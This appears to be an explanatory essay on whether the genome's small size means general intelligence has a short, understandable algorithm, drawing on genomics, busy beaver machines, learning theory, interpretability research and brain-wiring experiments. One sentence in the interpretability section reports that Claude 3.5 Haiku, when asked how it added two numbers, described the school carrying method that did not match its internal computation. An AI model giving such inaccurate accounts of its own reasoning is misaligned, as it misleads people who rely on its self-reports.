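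Single-letter changes make up about 1.2% of the difference between the real human and chimpanzee genomes when measured as a share of the genome. Nielsen's 125 million letters are about 4% of the genome, close to the total after adding the letters in medium-sized insertions and deletions. The complete ape genomes of 2025 let researchers also compare the long repetitive regions that earlier versions had left out. Yoo and colleagues found that between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome doesn't line up one-to-one with another's. According to The Panda's Thumb, the total for humans and chimpanzees is between 13.3% and 14.9%.

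Using these newer figures in Nielsen's calculation would be a mistake. They would more than triple the number of bits, to between 820 and 920 million before he halves them. But by the same method, two chimpanzees can differ by 8.8% and two gorillas by 13.8%, so most of the mismatch cannot explain the differences in ability between species. Yoo and colleagues attribute the gaps to regions that change quickly, and partly to the difficulty of aligning repeats. A repeated stretch also holds much less information than its length suggests, because it can be described by one copy and the number of times it repeats.

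The part that matters is probably much smaller than Nielsen's figure. Luo, Mangan and colleagues (2026), in *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes refine the identification of rapidly evolved regions*, think that only a small fraction of the tens of millions of mutations between humans and chimpanzees probably contribute much to specifically human traits. They compared 20 complete genomes from humans and other apes and found 1,596 regions that changed unusually fast in human ancestors. Together these regions contain about 1.7 million letters, or 0.05% of the genome, and would fit in less than half a megabyte. Some of them increase gene activity in developing brain cells. But the list is not an inventory of what makes people intelligent, because the regions changed fast partly because they have high mutation rates, and a single decisive mutation in an otherwise stable region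 would not appear on it.

Deutsch may well be right that the difference is tiny, but that doesn't support what he infers from it. A commenter in the same discussion imagines that intelligence requires four things, A, B, C and D, and that chimpanzees lack only D. D would then be the whole difference between humans and chimpanzees, yet D alone would be useless to someone building a machine. The difference between the two genomes measures only how much the program was edited, so the program itself could be any length.

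The edit might not contain any new principle either. An engineer can make a language model much more capable by changing one number in its training code, the number of layers in the network. Yoo and colleagues mention several genes found only in humans that are associated with the evolution of the frontal cortex, and our ancestors' brains may have changed partly through a similar enlargement. In that case, most of the algorithm would be in the DNA that humans share with chimpanzees, and perhaps with mice. Nielsen acknowledges this possibility but guesses that the most interesting principles are in the part specific to humans.

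### Development, chance and the cell

Myers rejects the premise that the brain's design is in the genome. In his account, the genome holds a collection of molecular tools with conditional instructions for using them, and the brain takes shape as hundreds of billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. One of his examples is RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that is active in the brain. He estimates that Kurzweil's compression would reduce it to about 12 bytes. But biologists needed experiments to learn that RHEB interacts with several other proteins and helps control how cells multiply, and nobody could have calculated this from the sequence.

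The 12-byte figure for RHEB is unfair to Kurzweil. Three DNA letters encode each amino acid in a protein, so RHEB takes 552 letters, or 138 bytes, and compression that relies on repeats elsewhere in the genome would not make it much smaller. Myers's main point doesn't depend on the size, since people can learn no more about what the protein does from 138 bytes than from 12.

Kurzweil replied that he was answering people who thought a brain would take trillions of lines of code. He added that the brain is highly repetitive: by his count, the cerebellum repeats a module with four types of neuron about ten billion times, and the cortex repeats a more complicated one about a billion times. Myers agreed about the repetition but wrote that each neuron in the cortex has a unique shape, and that these differences matter and the genome does not specify them. He also argued that the amount of information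 in a seed does not limit how complex the process that grows from it can be.

Whether that is true depends on what complexity means. A program of a few lines can print a billion digits of pi. The digits look patternless, but their description length is only a few lines, because those lines are enough to reproduce them. Similarly, growth can make a brain look far more elaborate than its genome without adding to its description length. Development can add information in this sense only by getting it from outside the genome.

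Chance is one such source, and it probably accounts for many of the differences among neurons that Myers describes. But identical twins have differently shaped neurons and can both learn algebra, so no particular set of shapes can be essential. The senses also supply an enormous amount of information, but most of it is learned content that a machine could learn too. Physics and chemistry contribute as well. Proteins fold by themselves, so the genome contains no instructions for folding them, but a computer simulation would have to include the relevant laws. The same laws apply to plants, so they are unlikely to contain a design for intelligence.

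Myers's objection is much stronger as a warning about how much work it would take to understand the design. If the effect of each gene depends on thousands of others, even a short design can take generations to figure out, and Kurzweil's calculation does not estimate that work.

The cell that reads the DNA raises a similar problem, because a fertilised egg contains proteins and other structures from the mother that the embryo's own DNA didn't produce. Byrnes's comparison of the genome with training code suggests an answer, because code depends on other software too. Karpathy's llm.c needs CUDA to run on Nvidia's chips. CUDA is far longer than llm.c, but it doesn't explain why GPT-2 can write grammatical English. Likewise, the machinery that reads genes is much the same in yeast, which has no neurons. In principle, the total should include the information the egg contributes. But this would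 undermine the argument only if the egg held a great deal of information specifically about brains, and there is no sign that it does.

### Whether size was ever a tight limit

Shuvaev and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck was beneficial because, to fit the brain's wiring into a small genome, evolution had to keep the patterns that were most useful and easiest to reuse. If they are right, the genome's small size is evidence that the design is orderly as well as short.

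But roughly nine-tenths of human DNA appears not to be constrained by natural selection, which suggests that the genome had room to spare. Hundreds of megabytes were available for more inborn knowledge, if it had been worth having. And if space was never scarce, there was less selection pressure to replace a clumsy design with a neat one.

One reply is that the more of the genome is useful, the more new mutations can do harm. Each child is born with about 70 new mutations. If a tenth of the genome matters, about seven of them fall in places where they could do harm, and if all of it mattered, all 70 would. Selection removes harmful mutations only when the people who have them leave fewer descendants, which limits how many it can remove in each generation. This creates evolutionary pressure to keep the useful part small.

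However, this constraint works more like a disadvantage that grows with each letter than a fixed limit, and a gene with a large enough benefit can outweigh it. The genome might also contain little knowledge for other reasons. Nothing that parents learn gets written into their DNA, and genes affect the mind only through growth, which makes it hard for them to specify something like how to chip a stone tool. Neither of these reasons would push evolution towards an elegant algorithm. Evolution may still have tended to find short designs because random mutation produces them more often, as the research on symmetrical molecules suggests, but that argument doesn't depend on the size of the genome.

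None of this affects the bottleneck, because even if every letter of the genome were useful, it would still be hundreds of thousands of times too small to list the brain's connections.

### What an upper bound proves

If somebody loaded a human genome into a perfect simulator of human cells and the womb, let a brain grow, connected it to a robot body and brought it up as a child, the result would have general intelligence. A program for general intelligence therefore exists that is no longer than the genome plus the simulator. Nobody could run such a program today, but the upper bound on its length doesn't depend on that. The bound rules out the pessimistic view that intelligence consists of 100 trillion separately specified connections that researchers would have to understand one at a time.

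The length of the genome sets only an upper limit on the size of the algorithm. The shortest program might take up tens of megabytes or a few pages. Kurzweil's million lines and Nielsen's 30 Bibles are therefore at best upper limits too, rather than estimates of its size. Even a program of tens of megabytes would not in itself be too big for people to understand. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, has tens of millions of lines, and thousands of programmers can maintain it by dividing up the work because other programmers wrote it to be read.

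A short description can also be hard to find. A program of 1,000 bits is only as long as about 125 characters of text, but there are 2^1,000 possible programs of that length, and no computer could ever try them all. An upper bound in megabytes allows vastly more candidates and doesn't show where to look among them.

The size of the genome should therefore not change Edmund's view much. Any animal with billions of neurons will have a genome too small to list its connections, whether or not people can understand the rules it uses instead. So Gottfried needs evidence about the rules themselves.

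## Why a short program can still be impossible to understand

The description length of something is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it. The size of the genome limits the description length of its algorithm, but working out what a program does is a separate task, which can take decades even when the program is shorter than a typical sentence.

Description length also depends on the programming language. A translator lets any general-purpose language run programs written in any other, so changing languages adds at most the translator's length. That addition can be large relative to a short program, though it hardly matters for one of many megabytes. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that a suitable choice of language can give one particular sequence any complexity. A language could, for example, have a one-letter command for general intelligence.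 Calling an algorithm short therefore means little unless the language was chosen without that algorithm in mind.

### Ten instructions

Some of the best evidence comes from Turing machines, a simple mathematical model of computation that the logician Alan Turing devised in 1936. The machines in question work on an endless tape of 0s and 1s, one square at a time, and are always in one of a few states, labelled with letters. The state and the symbol on the current square determine what the machine writes there, which way it moves and which state comes next. Here is the whole program of one machine with five states:

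| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, go right, state B | write 1, go left, state C |
| B | write 1, go right, state C | write 1, go right, state B |
| C | write 1, go right, state D | write 0, go left, state E |
| D | write 1, go left, state A | write 1, go left, state D |
| E | stop | write 0, go left, state A |

Each of the ten instructions has 21 possibilities: two symbols, two directions and five states make 20 combinations, and the machine can also stop. That gives 21^10, or about 16.7 trillion, possible machines. Picking out one of them takes

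10 × log₂ 21 ≈ 44 bits

which is less than six letters of ordinary text. Starting in state A on a tape of 0s, this machine writes three 1s while moving right, writes a fourth and turns back. Nothing in the table suggests how long it will go on. It stops after 47,176,870 steps.

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked how long a machine with a given number of states can run on a blank tape before it stops. The following year he called the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present", and Allen Brady didn't publish a proof of the answer, 107 steps, until 1983. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state machine above in 1989. Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove it held the record. In 2022 volunteers, most of them without academic posts, began working on the problem together online, and in 2024 a contributor known as mxdys completed a computer-checked proof that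 the machine does hold the record.

The proof in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) establishes whether each of 181,385,789 machines ever stops, leaving out machines that are equivalent to others. General methods settled all but 13 of them. One of the 13, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than 5 × 10^51 steps before it starts to repeat. Every attempt to classify another, Skelet #17, failed until Xu (2024) showed in *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* that it never stops. The computer-checked proof for Skelet #17 alone is almost 7,000 lines long.

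Turing proved that no single procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Any method that works for some programs will fail for others (Quanta Magazine, 2025), so researchers have to keep inventing new methods for the programs that existing methods can't settle.

### The sixth state

A sixth state lengthens the program only to about 56 bits, but nobody has solved the six-state case. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists a machine, found in June 2025, that stops only after more steps than a tower of 11 million tens, each the exponent of the one below. Another machine found that month takes far longer to stop.

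Whether Antihydra, the best-known unsolved machine, ever stops depends on a sequence of numbers that starts with 8. Each number is one and a half times the previous one, rounded down to a whole number, so the sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. Antihydra stops only if, at some point, the sequence has included more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Blanchard and colleagues put the chance of this at about 1 in 10^224,394,395, but nobody has proved that it won't happen. Brubaker, in *Why busy beaver hunters fear the Antihydra*, attributes the difficulty to a resemblance to the Collatz conjecture, a notoriously hard problem about a similar rule.

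Researchers are solving many of the other six-state machines. According to BusyBeaverWiki, the number of undecided ones fell from 1,458,704 in May 2023 to 1,003 at the end of August 2026, and to 608 by 30 October. The last figure counts equivalent machines once; without that adjustment it is 1,303. Much of September's progress came from AI solvers, according to that month's issue of *TMBR*, BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter. Blanchard and colleagues' prediction that nobody would ever prove the six-state value was a joke about the failed predictions for four and five states.

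Antihydra is weaker evidence for Edmund than it first appears. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* says that mxdys reported the machine's strange behaviour in June 2024 and that another enthusiast discovered its high-level rules soon afterwards. So people have reverse-engineered Antihydra in the ordinary sense. They can say what it does at each stage and write another program that does the same, even though they can't prove whether it ever halts. Someone who wants to build AGI needs to know how the genome's algorithm learns, but doesn't need a proof of what it would do if it ran forever. Skelet #17 is closer to what Edmund fears. It was on a list of unsolved machines in 2003, and nobody could explain its behaviour until about twenty years later.

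### General learners that nobody can run

General learning can also be described very briefly, as Ray Solomonoff did in 1964. Solomonoff induction predicts the next symbol in a sequence by considering every program that could have produced the symbols so far. A program of L bits gets a weight of 2^−L, so each additional bit halves the weight.

Suppose, for simplicity, that only two programs fit the sequence 0101. A 10-bit program repeats 01 forever, and a 14-bit program prints 0101 followed by endless 1s. Their weights are in the ratio 2^−10 to 2^−14, or 16 to 1, so the probability that the next symbol is 0 is 16/17, about 94%.

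This scheme has a strong guarantee, which applies to any weighted mixture of predictors. Sterkenburg measures a predictor's loss on each symbol as −log₂ of the probability it gave to the symbol that came up, so a probability of 1/2 means a loss of 1 bit and 1/4 means a loss of 2 bits. The mixture's total loss can exceed that of any predictor in it by at most −log₂ of that predictor's starting weight. A predictor that starts with a weight of 1/1,024 can therefore finish at most 10 bits ahead, however long the sequence. This is because the probability the mixture gives to the whole sequence is a weighted sum of the probabilities its predictors give, so it is at least 1/1,024 of the probability this predictor gives.

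AIXI, a theoretical agent from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, extends the idea to decisions, and its definition fits on a line or two. It weights every program that could be producing its observations and rewards, again favouring short ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

No computer can run either of them exactly, however much time and memory it has. Finding every program that fits the data would require knowing which programs eventually print the right symbols, and Turing's result rules that out. A computer can approach the correct weights by running more programs for longer, but *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains that nobody can tell how close it has got. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) finds that no computable version behaves the same way in the long run, so a practical approximation loses the guarantee.

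The philosopher Hilary Putnam had identified the obstacle in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, a second program can run that predictor at each step and output whichever symbol the predictor rates as less likely. The predictor will never learn the resulting sequence, even though the sequence is computable.

Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff's formula offers much guidance, which is a reason not to treat it as the simple core of intelligence and practical learners as rough versions of it. The formula's guarantee depends on giving every candidate some weight, and it is not clear what its preference for short programs contributes. A short formula for ideal prediction is therefore poor evidence that Gottfried will find an equally short method that works.

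### Legg's theorem

Shane Legg (2006), in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considered whether a predictor that computers can run might be equally elegant. Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, allowed such a predictor unlimited time and data. It reads the symbols so far and names the next one, and it counts as having learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. He then worked out how long a predictor must be to learn every sequence with a description length of n bits or less. If K stands for description length and c for a fixed constant, any such predictor p satisfies

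K(p) > n − c

The proof uses Putnam's trick. A program for the contrary sequence needs only a copy of p and a few instructions to reverse its output, so the sequence has a description length of at most K(p) + c. Since p never learns this sequence, if p learns every sequence with a description of up to n bits, the contrary sequence's description must be longer than n bits. K(p) + c must therefore be greater than n, so a predictor that learns a wide enough range of sequences can't be short. Legg also showed that a predictor only slightly longer than n bits can learn all the sequences with descriptions of up to n bits.

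His other main result is that for large n, no one can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to n bits, even though such predictors exist. If there were such a proof, a short program could find one by checking all possible proofs in order, then print the predictor it is about. This program would describe the predictor using only a fixed number of instructions plus the roughly log₂ n bits needed to write down n. But any such predictor's description length has to be roughly n or more, which is a contradiction when n is large. Legg estimates that this limit is at around 1,000 bits. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly a matter of experiment.

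The theorem has much less bearing on human intelligence than its conclusion suggests, even though that conclusion sounds like Edmund's position. Legg also proved that one short, fixed program eventually learns to predict every sequence whose first n symbols take fewer than 2^n steps to compute for all large enough n. For 100 symbols, this allows about 10^30 steps, which would take a computer 40,000 years at a billion billion steps per second. Only sequences that take longer to compute can require a long predictor, and learning algebra doesn't require predicting them.

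The short program is also too slow to be practical. After 100 symbols, it runs every program of up to 100 bits for 2^101 steps each. So the theorem doesn't settle whether a short program could quickly learn the kinds of patterns people learn from limited data. Legg acknowledged that accounting for learning speed would make the analysis much harder.

The result about proofs has a similar weakness. It concerns a perfect guarantee for every sequence up to a certain length, and human beings don't meet that standard either. Engineers have no such guarantee for the short programs that train language models, but they can see that the programs work. Gottfried wants an explanation of why the genome's algorithm is good at learning about this world, and the theorem doesn't rule one out.

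### What No Free Lunch implies

The No Free Lunch theorems, which David Wolpert developed in the 1990s, partly with William Macready, describe average performance over all possible problems. For example, a lamp controlled by two switches could follow any of 16 rules, because the switches have four settings and the lamp can be on or off in each. A learner who has seen three of the settings still has two rules to choose between, one with the lamp on in the fourth setting and one with it off. If all 16 rules are equally likely, every way of guessing is right half the time.

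Sterkenburg says the lesson for machine learning is that learners need inductive biases, which are assumptions that help them in some circumstances and make them fail in others. He adds that the exact results depend on how one defines the problem and success, and that sufficiently weak definitions allow a free lunch.

Applied to the brain, the theorems imply that the genome's algorithm must favour some patterns over others. But that bias might be very simple, such as the one-line assumption that what has happened often will probably happen again. The theorems also don't rule out a single algorithm for everything people can learn, because the real world is far more orderly than a rule drawn at random, which usually has no pattern to find.

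### Arbitrary programs and evolved ones

Edmund's argument also depends on an average. He asks how likely people are to work out an arbitrary program of a given complexity, and most such programs are patternless files that do nothing. The five-state Turing machines are one of the few large sets of programs that researchers have examined completely, and the average there is very favourable, with only about one machine in 14 million needing its own proof. Many do something simple, such as moving to the right for ever, and a computer can determine whether they ever stop without anyone examining them.

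The difficulty lies mostly in the few machines that do something elaborate, and general intelligence is elaborate. Edmund could therefore improve his question by asking only about programs that do something remarkable. But he would then need evidence about how often people can understand such programs, and the dialogue contains only one example, the theory of everything.

Evolution further limits which designs are likely. It builds on what already exists, mostly through small changes, and each generation has to survive with the result, even if a new brain circuit is only half finished. A design like the record-breaking Turing machine, where changing one of ten instructions can alter everything that follows, would be almost impossible to improve this way. Evolution works better on designs in which one part can change without ruining the others, and such designs are also easier for people to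 analyze.

Biologists have had a lot of success in understanding evolved systems. A person can understand the heart as a pump with valves without following every muscle cell. *Is intelligence understandable in principle?*, a page on the website of If Anyone Builds It, answers "Probably" and draws a comparison with biochemistry. There was plenty to understand about what animates flesh, though before biochemistry existed people could reasonably have doubted that anyone would ever understand it.

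Small useful steps don't always lead to separate parts, though. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon reported evolving logic circuits in a computer simulation. The successful circuits were usually tangled when the goal stayed the same, but when it kept switching between tasks with shared sub-problems, they developed a separate module for each sub-problem. Animals also face changing tasks with a lot in common, such as finding different foods in different places, so the experiment gives Gottfried some encouragement. It also shows that evolution can produce a tangled design.

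### An evolved chip and a trained network

In 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved a circuit on a real chip, of a type that users can rewire by loading a string of bits. The circuit had to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone. Thompson used 100 of the chip's cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure, and left out the clock that designers normally use to keep the parts of a circuit in step. He started with 50 random strings, tried each on the chip, and bred new strings from the best ones, with occasional mutations. After a few thousand generations, the circuit distinguished the tones almost perfectly.

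Fewer than 40 of the cells mattered. Some of these had no wired route to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a fixed value. It also did worse when he moved it to a different part of the chip, or when the temperature was well outside the range in which it had evolved. The circuit evidently relied on physical effects that digital designers try to suppress. Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later traced much of its activity but couldn't fully explain how it detected the length of a pulse.

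Neel Nanda and colleagues had more success in 2023 with a small neural network trained to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. On such a clock, 100 + 20 makes 7. Gradient descent had set the network's weights, more than 200,000 of them, and nobody had told it how to add. The researchers found that the network represented each number as an angle, a certain number of turns around a circle. It then combined the angles with an identity from school trigonometry:

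cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

Finally it compared the combined angle with the angle of every possible answer, and the correct answer gave the closest match. The network did this for several speeds of rotation at once, because a wrong answer may come close at one speed but not at every speed. The network failed when the researchers removed the parts of the calculation that belonged to these speeds, but it continued to work when they removed the rest.

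The network took millions of bits to write down and the chip only 1,800, yet the network was easier to understand. The gap in size is partly misleading, because the 1,800 bits didn't include the physical quirks that the circuit depended on. But the researchers studying the network could also read every number in it and repeat any calculation exactly, whereas Thompson had to infer much of what was happening inside the silicon. They also knew precisely what the network was supposed to compute, and the mathematics they needed was centuries old.

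Neuroscientists' access to the brain is more like Thompson's access to his chip. But the brain's algorithm can't depend on the quirks of one piece of hardware, because it has to work in billions of people whose neurons all differ. It should therefore be less strange than the tone detector, though not as tidy as the addition network.

Researchers have since decoded parts of much larger networks. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that several mid-sized language models also add numbers by a method that uses rotations. The same year, a team at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. According to the website of If Anyone Builds It, language models sometimes put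 9.11 above 9.9 because they process the numbers as dates. People could describe these unexpected solutions in familiar terms, which counts against Edmund's fear of alien concepts. But the Anthropic team said its tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it had tried, and even those explanations covered only part of what the model was doing.

Being able to see every part of something isn't always enough to understand it, either. In September, Landymore (2026) reported in *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved...* that mathematicians were still working through an AI-generated proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They found it close to incomprehensible, even though every step was on the page. But they had not had it for long, and people often need years to absorb a difficult proof.

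Researchers have decoded methods of addition that neural networks learned, while the legibility hypothesis is about an algorithm that does the learning. Such an algorithm could be easier to decode, because it may be far smaller than everything it learns. But researchers studying addition could compare each network with arithmetic they already understood, and they have no comparable theory of general learning.

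## Whether the brain runs one general learning algorithm

Neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain learns, but they know a lot about how its parts differ, which affects how many algorithms anyone would have to find. If one learning algorithm runs in most of the brain, a single discovery might be enough for Gottfried, but if the brain is a collection of programs that evolved separately to handle faces, food, mates and so on, researchers would have to work them out one by one. Some researchers now hold an intermediate view, in which an elaborate set of inborn rewards guides what a fairly simple algorithm learns.

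### Learning from scratch

Byrnes defends a version of the single-algorithm view in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*. By his definition, a part of the brain learns from scratch if its outputs at first help the animal no more often than chance, and become useful only through learning during the animal's lifetime. A neural network with random weights learns from scratch in this sense, and so does a blank flash drive, because it holds nothing useful until someone stores data on it.

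Even in a brain region that learns from scratch, the genome supplies the rules for changing connections and producing outputs, the large-scale wiring plan, and settings such as how fast each area learns, so the region is not a blank slate. Learning from scratch also doesn't imply a single algorithm. Byrnes points out that the cortex could run 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 places and still learn from scratch.

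Byrnes thinks more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch. The cortex and the striatum, a set of structures beneath the cortex that help select actions, make up roughly 80% of the brain, and the cerebellum, at the back of the head, makes up roughly another 10%. He calls these parts the Learning Subsystem. The rest, which he calls the Steering Subsystem, is mainly the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small structure just above it. He thinks the parts of the Steering Subsystem work from birth and contain the instincts.

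If he is right, anything useful that a newborn does without learning it must come from the Steering Subsystem. He cites Blumberg and Adolph, who argued in 2023 that the cortex doesn't control movements of the eyes, face, head and limbs at birth, and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. The brainstem can do more than people often assume. In mice, for example, it contains a circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another that makes the mouse run away. So a foal walking within hours of birth is consistent with his view.

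The evidence from newborns is hard to interpret. Some psychologists believe that newborns imitate adults who stick out their tongues, while others say that newborns also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music. A three-month-old has had about 4 million waking seconds to learn, and may have begun learning in the womb. The hypothesis is also hard to refute because its defenders can attribute almost any early skill to the brainstem or to prior learning. A critic would have to find a useful behaviour that is not learned and trace it to the cortex.

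Byrnes also argues from the cerebellum's roughly 50 billion granule cells, which make up more than half of the brain's neurons. These tiny cells combine incoming signals in a huge number of ways. He thinks each cell connects to nearby inputs at random, partly because the genome is far too small to list the connections. Genetically identical fruit flies differ in the equivalent wiring, though he is less sure about vertebrates. If the connections are random, the cells that receive the combined signals must learn what those signals mean before they can use them.

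### One algorithm across the cortex

Cortical uniformity is the hypothesis that every part of the cortex runs more or less the same algorithm. An adult's cortex handles vision, hearing, movement, language and planning, so uniformity makes sense only if the different areas learn their functions. Byrnes believes a researcher who understood how one area works would be well on the way to understanding all the others.

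Areas of the cortex differ in thickness, in the shapes of their neurons and in what they connect to, and most have between three and six layers of cells. Byrnes thinks they all run one algorithm with different settings, because the three-layered cortex changes into the six-layered kind gradually, through intermediate forms. An engineer can shrink some parts of a neural network until they disappear, and the network will still be able to learn at each stage, whereas a programmer can't turn a sorting program into an unrelated one by small steps and have a useful program at every step. The comparison is suggestive, but it relies on anatomy, and two pieces of tissue that look alike could still change their connections by different rules.

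Jacob Cannell went further in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), an essay on the forum Less Wrong. He proposed that the brain starts with rough initial assumptions about the world, a reward system and a general learning algorithm, and acquires everything else. People would learn all their significant mental algorithms except the learning and reward machinery, the rough layout of the brain and a small library of simple circuits. He noted that the genome can build even the main visual area, with some 200 million neurons, by repeating a simple pattern.

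Cannell also reported that many different learning algorithms develop the same features as the visual cortex when researchers train them on suitable images. He called this a computational proof that the cortex uses one algorithm, but it shows only that one algorithm could be enough. If many algorithms produce the same features, finding those features in a brain doesn't reveal which algorithm produced them. But Gottfried needs only a functional equivalent, and this result suggests that there may be many, at least for early vision.

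### The rewired ferrets

The best-known evidence for a general cortical algorithm comes from ferrets that see with the part of the brain that normally processes sound. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes how surgeons operated on newborn animals without touching the cortex itself. They damaged one of the usual destinations of nerve fibres from the eyes and cut the fibres that carry sound signals to the auditory thalamus, a relay station on the way to the cortex. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the vacant relay, which passed their signals on to the auditory cortex.

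In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) showed these rewired ferrets striped patterns at various angles. Neurons in a normal visual cortex respond most strongly to lines at one angle, and neighbouring neurons usually prefer similar angles. In some places the preferences are arranged around a point like the blades of a pinwheel. The rewired auditory cortex developed all three features, and its neurons were as selective about angle as those in a normal visual cortex. The auditory cortex of two ordinary ferrets did not respond to the stripes.

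The rewired cortex only partly resembled normal visual cortex, though. It had 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in the visual cortex of normal ferrets, and its map of angles was less regular. Its internal wiring had also changed. When the researchers injected a tracer to find which neurons connected to a given spot, they found an average of 12 separate patches in both the rewired cortex and the normal visual cortex, but only 4 in the normal auditory cortex. The maps came from just four rewired animals and three normal ones.

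Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes a related experiment that tested whether the ferrets experienced these signals as sight or sound. The researchers rewired only one side of the brain and trained the ferrets to go left when they saw a light with the normal side and right when they heard a sound. When the researchers then presented a light to the rewired side, the ferrets went left, so they treated it as a light. Their vision on that side was less sharp than normal.

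*Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) describes a further test of the rewired ferrets. They could still detect a light after researchers destroyed the usual visual pathway on the rewired side. When the researchers also destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets mostly lost this ability, though they could still detect sounds. Makin and Krakauer accept that the ferrets were using the auditory cortex to detect the light, but not that it had acquired a new function. The ferrets only had to notice a light, not tell one angle from another. In Makin and Krakauer's view, the auditory cortex could already detect signals and simply did so with a new input. They argue that no part of the cortex can take on just any function, even early in life.

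Their objection weakens the case for cortical uniformity less than it might seem to, because if the auditory and visual areas already ran the same algorithm, neither would need a new one to process the other's input. The ferret researchers thought the simplest explanation was that the main sensory areas perform similar operations whichever sense they serve. But the experiments only replaced one sense with another, so they provide no direct evidence that the areas used for planning or language run the same algorithm as the visual cortex.

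Cannell also cites blind people who navigate by making clicks and listening to the echoes, which they process largely in what is normally visual cortex. Makin and Krakauer's alternative is a bigger problem for Cannell here. They say that much of the cortex receives input from several senses in everyone, so a blind person may only be strengthening connections that were already there. They describe a similar case in mice, where some cells near the patch of cortex for one whisker also responded to that whisker. After a stroke destroyed the patch, neighbouring cells did not switch to the whisker, but those that already responded to it did so more strongly if the researchers plucked all the other whiskers, which forced the mouse to rely on it.

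### Many specialised programs

Cosmides and Tooby have compared the mind to a Swiss army knife and called it "a crowded zoo of evolved, domain-specific programs". On this view, known as evolved modularity, each program solves one problem that mattered to our ancestors, such as recognising faces, finding food, choosing a mate or watching for predators. The view is appealing because an animal that has to learn by trial and error which snakes are dangerous may die from its first mistake, so natural selection should favour innate knowledge of the danger.

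Tooby (2015), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, turned this into an argument about AI. His law is that any program that makes a creature intelligent about one thing makes it stupid about others. Brains are tiny compared with the world, so evolution selected shortcuts that were small enough to fit and still worked very well. A shortcut works by ignoring nearly everything, so it fails wherever what it ignores is important. For example, a program that predicts very well where a thrown stone will land is no help in predicting what an angry neighbour will do. Tooby concluded that there "can be no master algorithm for general intelligence", and that intelligence grows by adding programs of different kinds.

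To combine its programs, the brain has to use each one only where it helps, translate between programs that store information in different forms, and decide which one wins when they conflict. Tooby experienced such a conflict halfway up a cliff in the Sierra, when his terror of falling interfered with getting to safety. Anyone rebuilding such a mind would need to work out how the brain coordinates its programs, as well as the programs themselves.

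The law is too strong as a claim about learning algorithms, because the real world is full of patterns that a general learner can exploit. This is also why the No Free Lunch theorems don't rule out such a learner. As Byrnes notes, engineers can train transformers to produce text, images, music or robot movements. Tooby could fairly reply that a trained network contains specialised machinery, such as the rotations that some language models use for addition, but gradient descent produced that machinery from random weights. An adult's mind could likewise contain many specialised mechanisms even if the genome supplied only one learning algorithm.

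The layout of the cortex is better evidence for Tooby's side. Cannell concedes that neuroscientists found the same areas in the same places doing the same things in each new brain they opened, and that this seems to strongly favour evolved modularity. By contrast, if engineers train a neural network twice from different random weights, the same job will usually end up in different units. One detailed map divides the human cortex into 180 areas. According to Makin and Krakauer, the cortical map of the body is largely in place at birth, before a baby has had much chance to practise using its body. Damage to particular areas can leave a person unable to recognise faces, often permanently.

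One explanation is that each area's function depends on its inputs. The genome routes signals from the eyes to the back of the brain, so vision develops there. An artificial network would show a similar pattern if engineers always attached the camera to the same part of it. This explains the senses well but language less well, since language usually depends more on the left half of the brain even though both ears connect to both halves. The layout can't be completely essential, though, because infants sometimes recover fully from serious brain damage.

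The two sides disagree mainly about the cortex, the part of the brain that matters most for learning algebra. Their slogans make the dispute sound broader than it is. Cosmides and Tooby's list of specialised programs includes ones for regulating heart rate and managing sleep, and Byrnes would also assign both jobs to specialised circuits in the brainstem and hypothalamus.

### A simple learner with elaborate rewards

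Adam Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind neuroscience researcher who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, accepts much of Byrnes's account but emphasises the rewards. He discussed them in a December 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. Engineers who build a neural network choose its architecture, learning rule, initial weights and the measure of success that training should improve. Machine-learning researchers tend to prefer simple measures, such as how well a language model predicts the next word. Marblestone suspects that evolution used many complicated measures, for different brain areas at different ages, which together act as a curriculum.

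He calls this a hunch and says nobody knows which algorithm the cortex runs. He suggests that the cortex might learn to predict any part of its input from any other part, such as a sight from a sound, or a reflex from the thought just before it.

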